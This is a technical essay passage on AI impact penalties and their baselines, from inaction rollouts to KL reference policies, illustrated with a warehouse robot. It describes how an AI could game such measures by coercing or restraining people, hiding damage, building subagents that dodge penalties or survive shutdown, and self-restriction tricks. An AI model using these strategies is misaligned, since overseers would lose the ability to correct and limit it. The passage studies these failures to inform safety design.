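Rollouts also affect when the AI benefits from restraining people. In a later exchange with Turner, Krakovna pointed out that once the AI has acted, people's reactions are part of the stepwise baseline, so the AI gains nothing by suppressing them. Before it acts, the rollout includes those reactions, so the AI prefers ways of working that lead people to change less. She considered this desirable because the same property stops an AI from hiding its effects in long chains of events. Turner agreed, provided the AI applied it as a reasonable person would, but he worried about an AI that constrains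 people in advance as much as it can.

In the warehouse, the robot could wedge the supervisor's door shut at 10:15 and break the lamp at 10:20. Wedging the door incurs a penalty for preventing whatever she would have done that morning if the robot had stayed idle. If that penalty is less than the 70 for her reaction to the broken glass, wedging the door first lowers the total penalty.

The next table assumes a deviation measure that records changes in the world, whoever makes them.

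| Treatment of human reactions | Reason to restrain people | Reason to act through people |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | Before and after the AI acts | None |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | None | For any effect that takes more than one step |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Before the AI acts | For effects beyond the end of the rollout |
| Human reactions exempt by rule | None | For any effect |

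Measures of what an AI could achieve through its own actions can also miss the power of people who act for it. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI that must not become more powerful itself could convince a human to do its bidding. They compare this to the problem of keeping an AI in a sealed box when it can talk to the person outside.

### Telling a free choice from a coerced one

An exemption for human reactions would be much safer if it covered only free choices. Turner asked for a way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for her own reasons after the AI acts, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, but he did not find one.

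His example of a forest fire shows why the line is hard to draw. An AI might light the fire itself, persuade someone to light it, incite someone without meaning to, start a complicated chain of events that convinces someone, or cause a tiny disturbance that ends in a fire. In all five cases, the fire happens only if the AI acts, and an AI with a perfect forecast could know this in advance. A counterfactual comparison gives the same answer each time, so any difference in responsibility must depend on something other than that comparison.

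Turner guessed that a solution might use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose a vase breaks only if the AI pushes it within reach and the human then hits it. Neither can break it alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole effect. Each comes second in half of the orders, and each gets a share of

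$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Now suppose the AI threatens the human into breaking the vase, which she would not otherwise have touched. The vase breaks only if the AI makes the threat and the human acts on it, so each again receives half the responsibility. In this simple form, the Shapley value does not account for coercion, so an AI can halve its responsibility by threatening a person into causing the harm instead of causing it directly.

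The exemption also requires a list of who counts as a person. Turner assumed the AI could identify every relevant agent. Krakovna suggested treating the whole environment the same way, because natural processes react to an AI too. That removes the need for a list, but if the reactions of the wind and the packer are both exempt, the AI can act through either.

Turner wanted to avoid value judgements because an impact penalty is supposed to work when an AI has learned human values badly. Krakovna later became less attached to that requirement. In the AXRP interview, she said that a measure that leaves out what people care about probably can't be useful. She mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is special, and the splash alone doesn't show which it is. She suggested putting human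 preferences into the weights on outcomes or into the description of the world that the measure uses.

The same approach could handle coercion, with people labelling examples of acceptable and unacceptable influence, but the penalty would then depend on the kind of learning it was meant to back up. Penalising the AI for human reactions avoids this dependence, and a deviation measure can at least detect the restraint this encourages, except for concealment and perfect edits. Penalising reactions is therefore the safer default of the two, though the designer would still have to exempt reactions that are part of the task's purpose.

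### Damage that people would repair

Repair is an exception to that default, because charging for what people do can lower the AI's penalty. To capture delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two inaction rollouts at every future step instead of at a single moment. For each option or auxiliary goal $x$, they add up its value along the rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k})$$

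Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights on all future steps add up to 1.

They did not apply this sum to damage that a human would repair, but the result follows directly. Suppose a breakage causes a loss of 1 at every step until somebody mends it. If nobody ever does, the penalty is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k = 1$$

If the supervisor mends it after $n$ steps, the sum stops there:

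$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k = 1-\gamma^n$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 5$, the penalty is $1 - 0.59 = 0.41$. A repair after one step would lower it to 0.10, and a repair after twenty steps would raise it to 0.88.

Suppose going around the lamp costs the robot 0.5 in lost time, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the damage would be permanent, the penalty is 1, so the robot goes around. If the robot predicts a repair after five steps, it drives through the lamp, which scores 0.09 better than going around. It can do this every morning, and the supervisor will have to replace the lamp each time.

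Some of this discount is reasonable, since a lamp that is missing for five minutes is a smaller loss than one that is gone for good. But with reachability as the measure, the expected repair counts twice, since it also keeps the state with a whole lamp within reach. With $k$ steps gone and $5-k$ to go, that state's reachability is $0.9^{5-k}$ if both discount factors are 0.9, so the loss at that step is less than 1. The total for that one state is

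$$0.1\sum_{k=0}^{4} 0.9^k\left(1 - 0.9^{5-k}\right) \approx 0.11$$

A weight of about 4.4 would be enough to make the robot go around the lamp again. It would also penalize every other change 4.4 times as heavily, including those the task requires.

The penalty also ignores the time and effort of the people who do the repair. When the AXRP host asked about an agent that mends a vase it has broken, Krakovna answered that discounting still penalizes the breakage, because the mending takes time. In that case the agent spends its own time, but if the supervisor does the mending, the robot can carry on with the boxes.

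Elapsed time is also a poor measure of work. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a repair that takes one person 50 minutes gives a penalty of 0.39. If ten people finish it in five minutes, the penalty is 0.05, although the total labour is the same. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their discounted measure accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any reward lost on the way, and they suggest adding a term for that loss. But a term for the agent's own lost reward would still leave out the supervisor's work on the repair.

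### Charging for damage and for repair

The simplest remedy is an inaction rollout in which nobody repairs anything. The penalty for the broken lamp is then the full 1, however diligent the supervisor is. The designer has to remove only the repair and keep the rest of her behaviour, because removing her altogether would also remove the shutdown at eleven, and with it the penalty for jamming the off-switch.

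Such a rollout overstates damage that grows over time. If the robot cracks a water pipe, somebody will close the valve within minutes. In the rollout nobody does, so the warehouse floods and the robot is penalized for a flood that people would have prevented. It might then refuse to work near the plumbing. The rollout also treats a box left slightly out of place as a permanent change, although the next packer would push it back.

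A designer could instead keep the repair in the rollout and add the work it takes to the robot's penalty. Suppose the labour and materials for replacing the lamp count for 0.7 on the same scale. If the supervisor finds and replaces the lamp, the robot's penalty is $0.41 + 0.7 = 1.11$. But if the robot hides the glass so well that nobody replaces the lamp, the penalty is only 1. The robot has a reason to conceal the damage whenever the work adds more to the penalty than the 0.59 that the repair removes.

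Penalising the robot for the work as soon as the lamp breaks, whether or not anyone later does it, removes that reason. The penalty is still 1.11 if the supervisor replaces the lamp, but it is $1 + 0.7 = 1.7$ if the breakage stays hidden, so the robot now does better if she finds the glass. Somebody has to decide how much to penalise the use of her time, which is another judgement about what people value, though an easier one than deciding what counts as coercion.

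The penalty still depends on a forecast of how soon people will act. If the robot expects a repair in five minutes and nobody comes, its penalty is 1.11 when it should have been 1.7. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI benefits from changing its model of the world so that its impact appears low, and an optimistic view of the supervisor would have that effect. A rollout without repair doesn't depend on her diligence. It suits a broken lamp, which stays as it is. For a pipe, where the harm depends on how quickly someone reaches the valve, the designer needs both the forecast and the penalty for the repair work.

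## Subagents and the AI's own later choices

An AI that can act through a packer can also act through a subagent, which is another AI it builds to pursue its goal. A baseline that restarts at every step handles subagents badly, because it removes only the AI's latest action and leaves the subagent in place.

Suppose the warehouse robot builds a second robot from spare parts at 10:15 and then stands still. At 10:20 the second robot drives through a lamp. Skipping the first robot's latest action makes no difference, because it was already doing nothing. So the first robot gets no penalty for the lamp, or for anything else the second robot does that day.

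Stuart Armstrong developed this argument in a series of posts in 2020. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the AI takes the no-op at every step once the subagent exists. In a world without randomness,

$$a_t = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} = T(s_t, \varnothing) = s'_{t+1} \;\Rightarrow\; d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) = 0$$

The actual state and the baseline state are the same, so every deviation measure gives zero. That includes Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of measurements, which doesn't refer to the AI's abilities. The only penalties left are those the AI incurs while building the subagent.

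### The red-button gridworld

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how a robot could avoid those as well. The robot lives in a small grid and earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The impact penalty depends on an auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The red button stands for some power that the designers don't want the robot to gain.

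The robot starts eight turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is $\gamma^8$. With an inaction baseline it would have stayed there, so the baseline value is always $\gamma^8$. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains in ability:

$$\max\big(0,\; V(s_t) - \gamma^8\big)$$

A short corridor to the blue button passes next to the red one. A long, winding corridor keeps the robot at least eight squares from the red button until a one-way door shuts behind the robot. Armstrong doesn't specify the discount factor. The table is based on a factor of 0.9 and the assumption that building a subagent takes five turns.

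| How a robot reaches the blue button | Turns | Discounted reward | Highest penalty at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot walks the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The robot walks the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The robot builds a subagent, which walks the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

With a heavy penalty, the robot does best by building the subagent, as long as that takes fewer than 19 turns. A subagent next to the red button could press it in one move. But the measure depends on how soon the original robot could get the button pressed, and that robot is still at home, eight turns away.

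Building the subagent needn't change this ability either. The robot assembles it without legs, programs it, and attaches the legs last. It programs the subagent to do nothing while the original robot is heading for the red button, and otherwise to do as it likes within some limits. Attainable utility is calculated by assuming the robot heads for the red button. In that case the subagent does nothing, so the robot's ability stays at $\gamma^8$ throughout.

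The limits matter if the red button lies in the short corridor, where the subagent would have to step on it to get through. The original robot could then get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and its attainable utility would climb to 1 as the subagent approached the button. The subagent is allowed to gain the ability to press the button but not to press it, so it has to go the long way round to avoid the penalty.

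That is a much weaker restriction, as an earlier version of the example shows. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. Any robot that steps on one of several glowing squares can teleport anywhere from then on. The penalty makes the original robot zigzag down a corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square. The subagent steps straight onto one and teleports to the blue button. Turner commented that the AI had made the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power, and he called this the main open problem in impact measurement.

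### Preserving an ability and capping one

A subagent doesn't undermine every measure under the inaction baseline. Armstrong's general result compares the AI's own ability with what the AI and its subagent could do together. Let $v_g(\pi_A, \pi_S)$ be the value for auxiliary goal $g$ when the AI follows policy $\pi_A$ and the subagent follows $\pi_S$, and let $\sigma(\pi_A)$ be the subagent's programmed response to $\pi_A$. Then

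$$V_A = \max_{\pi_A} v_g\big(\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_S} v_g(\pi_A, \pi_S) = V_{AS}$$

The penalty depends on $V_A$, the ability of the AI alone, but the designer cares about $V_{AS}$, the ability of the AI and its subagent together. $V_{AS}$ is at least as large as $V_A$ because the pair could always choose the programmed response.

A penalty that keeps $V_A$ from falling below the baseline also keeps $V_{AS}$ from falling below it. But if the penalty keeps $V_A$ from rising above the baseline, $V_{AS}$ can still rise as far as the subagent's power allows. Such a penalty limits only what the pair actually does, because $V_A$ is the maximum over a set of options that includes their actual behaviour.

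Relative reachability counts only losses, so it survives. In another of Armstrong's grids, the red button is 15 turns away and there is only one set of legs. A robot that gives its legs to an independent subagent can no longer reach the button, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its attainable utility falls from 0.21 to zero and it is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders, because it can then order the subagent to press the button.

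Attainable utility counts both gains and losses in the original robot's ability, so the subagent has to keep that ability exactly where it was. Armstrong imagines a subagent that takes the only legs and stays within eight squares of the red button. It would step on the button if ordered to, always taking eight turns to get there, but the order never comes. He compares this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card.

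| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| List of measurements of the world | Undermined | Survives |
| Relative reachability | Undermined | Survives |
| Attainable utility | Undermined | Mostly undermined |

The inaction baseline does better because the subagent never existed in it. If the AI builds a subagent and then does nothing, the actual world still differs from that baseline.

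The entry for attainable utility rests on hand-made examples. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to satisfy many constraints, and Armstrong gives no general method for doing so. He expects a capable subagent to manage it, and it would only have to bring the penalty below what the AI would otherwise incur. *Subagents and impact measures*, his short summary of the series, concludes that a subagent mainly defeats the purpose of attainable utility, which was to limit the AI's power.

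Relative reachability is less secure than it appears in the table. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI can still gain power through a subagent, and that a powerful enough AI can do a lot of damage without losing any of its own options.

The result is also a problem for human correction, because a subagent undermines the penalty on gains, the part of the measure that kept agents from disabling their off-switch in the Correction experiment.

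### Penalizing the AI when it builds the subagent

Krakovna replied to Armstrong that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses all delayed effects, whether or not a subagent causes them. With rollouts, the warehouse robot receives its penalty at 10:15, because the second robot breaks the lamp in the rollout that follows its construction, while the lamp stays intact in the rollout after a no-op.

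In Armstrong's grid, the rollouts don't detect the subagent because it never does anything that the auxiliary goal rewards. Krakovna concluded that an AI could avoid detection only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and that a designer could choose goals that rule out such subagents. One such goal would reward any state except the one just before the AI built the subagent. If the AI does nothing, the world stays in that state and the goal goes unmet, but a subagent will soon change something and so meet the goal.

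This works in a grid where nothing else moves. In a warehouse, a packer would change the state within a minute, so both rollouts would meet the goal and the difference between them would disappear. The goal also doesn't distinguish a subagent's actions from the robot's own, since a robot that clears the aisle itself changes the state too.

Armstrong objected that designers would first have to define a subagent, which he thinks is impossible. A boulder that the robot sets rolling could also press the blue button, but it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had wanted to press the red one. Krakovna answered that her method only requires recognizing the starting state.

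His other objection is harder to answer. A penalty for building a subagent deters the AI only if it is larger than the penalty for doing the work itself. Doing nothing forever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want some work done and will set the penalty's weight low enough for the AI to act. At that weight, building a subagent may be the way to do something useful with the smallest penalty.

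Krakovna accepted that building a subagent in effect switches the AI from a stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, and that the AI can gain from the switch. Her example is a car on a winding road. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline compares every turn of the wheel with letting the car run off the road, so it penalizes the AI at every bend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 20 at each of ten bends, and 30 for the whole trip's effect on the world. An AI that drives the car itself incurs 200 for steering, while one that builds a driver and then sits still incurs only a single penalty of 30. Krakovna called this a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

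The rollouts also have to consist of no-ops. If they use some other policy, the AI can program the subagent to behave well only while the AI follows that policy. The AI then does nothing in the real world, which signals to the subagent that it isn't in a rollout and can do almost anything. With no-op rollouts, the AI does nothing in both cases, so it can't send this signal.

Krakovna's reply answers most of the objection when the danger is damage that happens before the rollout ends and that the deviation measure records, but it doesn't help when the danger is the subagent's power. A subagent that learns to teleport but never touches the red button incurs no penalty, however long the rollouts are. The AI may also still prefer to delegate work that it could have done more safely itself.

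Turner tried to close the power loophole by replacing the auxiliary goals with the AI's own main goal. The penalty would apply when the AI became better able to achieve that goal than it would be after a no-op. A subagent that kept this ability low would also limit the AI's success, so the AI would seem to have no reason to build it. In the Correction grid, an agent under this penalty disabled the switch only at weights of 0.125 or less, while the earlier model-free agent disabled it at weights up to 1.

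Armstrong got around this too, by making the subagent's program depend on when the AI finishes building it. If the AI builds without pausing, the subagent waits one turn before pursuing the goal. If the AI pauses once and finishes a turn late, the subagent starts immediately. Work on the goal begins at the same time in both cases, so building on any given turn leaves the AI no better off than pausing, and the penalty is zero. This problem remained after all of Turner's other changes, which he took as evidence that it is a harder one, though he didn't think it insurmountable.

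### Paying to restrict later choices

An AI can exploit the loophole without a second machine. Attainable utility depends on what the AI could do later, so the AI can lower its penalty by making itself unable to do certain things. In the red-button grid, if the robot could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could take the short corridor without ever becoming able to reach the red button quickly. A subagent is a very precise way to impose such a restriction.

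Armstrong treats this as a case of time-inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices. Others can exploit such an agent by getting it to give up reward in exchange for restrictions that do it no good.

In his example, a robot with a stepwise baseline starts seven steps from a red button. It earns $r$ for first reaching a blue button, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of $p$ for first reaching the red one. Moving from $n$ to $m$ steps away from the red button incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps, passes three squares from the red button and ends seven steps from it. The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button before returning.

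The robot can also block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, which takes no time. To reach the red button, which lies to the south, it would then have to wait beside the corridor's nearest point until the block ended and take three steps. Its attainable utility drops immediately from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^{n+3}$, and the robot is penalized once for this drop. Walking to the blue button afterward doesn't change the attainable utility, because the wait would be the same from anywhere along the way.

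Armstrong requires $n$ to be greater than 30. The last column uses $n = 31$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $r = 2$ and $p = 1$.

| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | $r\gamma^8$ | $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ | 0.36 |
| Long route | $r\gamma^{46}$ | $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ | −0.86 |
| Blocks itself, then takes the short route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$ | 0.41 |

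The robot would therefore accept a loss of up to about 0.05 to get the block. It did not plan to go south, so the block takes away only moves that it would never have made, but the penalty depended on those moves.

Armstrong's inequality doesn't hold for every discount factor. At 0.95, a 31-turn block costs more than it saves, because it reduces the robot's ability too much. But the robot doesn't need such a long block. Twelve turns are enough to cover the walk, and the saving over the unblocked short route is then

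$$2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7) - p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}) = p\,\gamma^3 (1 - \gamma^4)^2 (2 + \gamma^4)$$

This is positive for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the conclusion stands with the shorter block.

The problem affects all three standard baselines, so restarting the baseline at every step does not cause it. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the actual robot incurs a penalty of $p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ when it passes three squares away. With the same numbers, the penalties over the eight steps of the short route total about 0.94, which is more than the reward of 0.86, so the robot stays at home. If it could keep the red button always seven turns away, it would incur no penalty and would go.

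Turner agreed that the other baselines can have the problem for the same reason. Whenever reaching the main goal would also make an AI better at an auxiliary goal, the AI will accept a small loss to restrict what it can do later. He added that this is sometimes good, because an AI might gain only the narrow ability its task needs rather than general power. He also thought solving time-inconsistency would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents.

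In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the fault to the deviation measure. If the measure doesn't depend on which actions are open to the AI, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and perhaps the previous one, and the AI has no reason to restrict its own future actions. A list of measurements of the world meets this condition, while attainable utility and relative reachability don't. Redescribing a restriction as part of the state, for example by saying that a robot that can't go south is in a different state, removes the inconsistency formally but doesn't change the behaviour.

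### Correcting the AI but not its subagent

A baseline that includes the supervisor's 11:00 shutdown gives the warehouse robot a reason not to jam its switch. But if it has built a second robot at 10:15, it can accept shutdown without penalty while the second robot keeps working. If the first robot's reward depends on the state of the aisle and not on who clears it, it also loses little by being off. The first robot would pass a test like Correction, even though the shutdown had not stopped the work.

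Reprogramming the original may not help either. If the robot could direct its subagent, the subagent's abilities would count as its own, so under a penalty on gains in ability the robot has a reason to give up control. Armstrong notes that the robot should program the subagent early and make the program hard to change, because being able to reprogram it would also count as power. A supervisor who then gave the original robot a better goal could not use that robot to redirect the subagent. By contrast, a penalty on losses gives the robot with one set of legs a reason to keep its subagent obedient, so whoever corrects that robot can also redirect the subagent.

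A subagent that serves as a backup, starting only when needed, can lower the AI's penalty in the same way as a replacement that people would have sent. Suppose clearing the aisle is a change of 60, nobody else would do it, and the first robot sets a second to clear it at eleven if the first has not begun. Under the stepwise baseline, the first robot's penalty for clearing the aisle at eleven is close to zero. A rollout from 10:15 that runs past eleven includes the backup's work, but a nine-minute rollout doesn't. Under the inaction baseline, the robot never built a backup, so the penalty remains 60. If the supervisor corrects the first robot by switching it off, the backup starts and does the work she meant to stop.

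A designer who uses rollouts therefore has to decide what happens to the subagent in them. Suppose the second robot adds 1 to the deviation for every minute it runs, and the shift ends at 18:00. If the rollout assumes that the supervisor stops both robots at 11:00, the penalty for building the second one is 45. If she doesn't know it exists, it runs until the end of the shift and the true figure is 465. The rollout should include her shutdown of the original robot but assume that nobody stops the subagent, unless there is good reason to think she would find it.

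## Trusted behaviour as the baseline

The baselines so far treat doing nothing as harmless. Lindner and colleagues object that this holds for a cleaning robot but not for an AI that must control something continuously. If an AI driving a car on a motorway stops acting, the car will probably crash, so the stepwise inaction baseline has the same fault as on Krakovna's winding road. An inaction baseline that starts before the journey avoids this, because the car never leaves home. But if the AI takes over from a human driver on the road, that baseline includes a crash too.

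Such a baseline makes safe driving look like the larger change. Suppose a crash would remove abilities worth 100. If the deviation measure counts gains and losses alike, staying on the road gets a penalty of 100 and crashing gets none.

Inaction can also do harm when somebody needs help. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, which uses the stepwise inaction baseline, describes a small grid with a person trapped in a large water vat. Breaking the vat does irreversible damage but frees the person. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route, and an agent with only its task reward freed the person 98.7% of the time. An impact penalty cut that to 0.3%. The person stays trapped in the baseline, so the agent was penalised for breaking the vat and got no credit for the rescue. A separate reward for improving the person's prospects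 raised the figure to 99.8%.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it in place of inaction. This is a reference policy, a trusted way of behaving that serves as the baseline. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the stepwise version is

$$s'_{t+1} = T\big(s_t,\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)$$

If the reference policy follows the road, an AI that also follows the road isn't penalised at the bends. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes a long time and isn't always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

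### Unconscious drivers and expected behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a driving example in an exchange with Krakovna about what people would naturally call an impact on them. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each driver with one who suddenly falls unconscious. Unconscious drivers would cause many accidents, leaving a commuter stuck in a huge traffic jam. By this baseline, other drivers therefore have an enormous impact on the commuter just by continuing to drive.

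Shah's alternative was to compare an agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so by this measure normal driving has almost no impact. A driver who fell unconscious and caused an accident would have a large impact.

Krakovna replied that the ordinary inaction baseline compares each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that a person, unlike a simulated agent, has no obvious starting time. The roads in that baseline would also stay empty, so the commuter would always feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour.

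Krakovna also objected to the alternative, because expected behaviour is itself a counterfactual, a designer would need a lot of subjective information to reconstruct it, and one person's expectations may conflict with each other. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to put this baseline into code. He had offered it as an account of what people call impact, and had no strong view on whether it would work as a penalty for preventing catastrophes.

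A baseline of expected behaviour would handle some corrections well. If everyone in the warehouse expects the robot to stop when the supervisor presses its off-switch, jamming the switch departs from the baseline, whether or not the robot provoked the shutdown. But expectations adapt, so if the robot breaks a lamp every morning for a month, people will come to expect broken lamps, and the breakage will no longer count as a departure.

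In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner suggested a more practical approach, which is to train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of the no-op at each step. This would help encode what should normally happen. The attainable utility penalty would then let a more capable AI improve on the simple policy without straying far from it. Turner gave no details of how to train the simple policy.

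### How people respond to a trusted robot

A reference policy changes which corrections the designer has to predict. An idle robot in the baseline leads to retries, redesigns and replacements, but nobody has a reason to replace one that is carefully clearing the aisle.

A baseline of trusted behaviour still includes routine corrections. If the supervisor switches every robot off at 11:00, she switches off the reference robot too, so jamming the switch counts as a departure from the baseline. If the AI has provoked the shutdown, only the stepwise version discourages resistance, as with the inaction baseline. In that version, the reference policy takes over after any glass has been broken and lets the supervisor switch it off.

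A reference policy can also hand every decision to a person. Marklund and colleagues describe a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent may delegate to a human at every step, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does. This baseline includes all the human's own changes of mind. But it is used to judge the agent's performance, and an agent is not penalised for exceeding it.

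### Comparing choices instead of outcomes

Most work with reference policies compares what the AI chooses with what the reference policy would choose, and leaves out the resulting states. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero if the AI takes each action as often as the reference policy does. If the AI always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats (the nat is the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms). If the reference policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite.

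This penalty requires no prediction of what people would do. A robot that sweeps broken glass under a shelf is penalised because trusted robots rarely do that, whether or not the supervisor would have found the glass. But the penalty can be small even when a change in behaviour has large consequences, so *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing how often each policy visits each state. This measure depends on what people do, because "the supervisor has closed the aisle" is a state. If the supervisor corrects a robot more often than she corrects the reference robot, it is further from the baseline, which gives it a reason to avoid her attention.

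Developers routinely use KL penalties when they train language models to earn rewards, which often come from human ratings. These penalties discourage a model from drifting away from a reference model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reference as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after the model has learned from example answers and before any reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself.

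### Past corrections and later ones

Which corrections a reference policy contains depends on when and how the designer made it. Suppose there are two ways to the boxes, a short route between the lamps and a long one around them. Human drivers used to take the short route on half of their trips. After several breakages the supervisor told them to stop, and they now take it on 1% of trips. The designer trains a reference policy to imitate the log of their trips. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

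If the log covers only trips after the correction, the reference policy takes the short route 1% of the time. The policy then includes the supervisor's correction without representing her or predicting what she would do. If half of the log comes from before the correction, the policy takes the short route 25.5% of the time. The robot then treats driving between the lamps as fairly normal, because the log records what people did but not which actions they later regretted.

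Now suppose the designer freezes the better version. In June the supervisor moves the lamps to another room, lays a cable across the long route and tells everyone to take the short one. The frozen policy still takes the long route on 99% of trips, so the old correction now works against the new one. A robot that always follows the new instruction has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ per trip, while one that keeps matching the frozen policy has none.

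The designer could instead update the reference every week to match the robot's own recent behaviour. For a single choice, the policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the lamps are still in the aisle, but the reward leaves them out, so the short route earns the robot 1 more than the long one. If $\beta = 1$, each week's training multiplies the reference's odds of taking the short route by $e \approx 2.7$. With a frozen reference, the share of trips on the short route stays at 2.7%. With weekly updates, it rises to 6.9% in the second week, 17% in the third, 36% in the fourth and 60% in the fifth. No single week's change looks alarming, but by the fifth week the supervisor's original correction has nearly vanished from the baseline.

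This drift can happen without the robot planning it. A robot that planned several weeks ahead would have a further reason to drive between the lamps today, because each such trip lowers the penalty for later ones. The supervisor could delete trips she objects to before each update, which would bring her later corrections into the reference. But she can only delete the trips she knows about, so the robot would gain by hiding the glass.

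Updated references are common in practice. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets the reference model to a recent snapshot of the model in training, because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate and slows learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the general form of the warehouse result, that $k$ stages with resets should have the same optimum as one stage with the weight $\beta/k$. In its experiments, however, resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a single stage. Gradual updating may therefore produce better policies than the formula for the optimum suggests. The experiments don't cover a model that tries to influence its own reference.

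Another option is to put later corrections into the reward and leave the reference unchanged. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a faulty reward function and a reference policy, which may come from simple rules or earlier use. They train an AI on the faulty reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's, and learn a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it where the reference policy's behaviour was preferred. They then repeat these steps with the corrected reward.

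The method uses the reference policy only for comparison and does not penalise the AI for departing from it. In June the supervisor would start preferring trips by the short route, and the reward would change to match. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed substantially fewer preferences. The preferences were simulated, so the tests did not cover people who are inconsistent or who miss damage that the AI has hidden.

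### New situations

A reference policy that imitates people contains corrections only for situations that have already come up. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this gap can defeat a KL penalty. They start from the fact that training an imitator keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, whereas safety requires a small $\mathrm{KL}(\text{AI} \,\|\, \text{trusted})$. Suppose trusted drivers never jam the off-switch, but the imitator gives jamming a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule jamming out. The imitator still models the drivers very well, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ is only 0.001. An AI that jams the switch one time in a thousand matches the imitator exactly, but its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

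Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator $\xi$, which considers every program that could predict the next action and gives more weight to shorter ones. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the supervisor's first day off. For every program that predicts the drivers well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the imitator can't rule out the second one.

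When $E$ occurs, there is therefore a policy $\pi$ whose expected utility exceeds any chosen level $v$ below the maximum, and whose divergence from the imitator over the AI's remaining lifetime, in bits, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, $U$ is the AI's utility function, $\xi(h)$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. If the right-hand side is 20 bits, an AI with a lifetime allowance of 20 bits can wait for the supervisor's day off and then pursue its reward with almost no restraint. The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the drivers behaved. More data helps only by making new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

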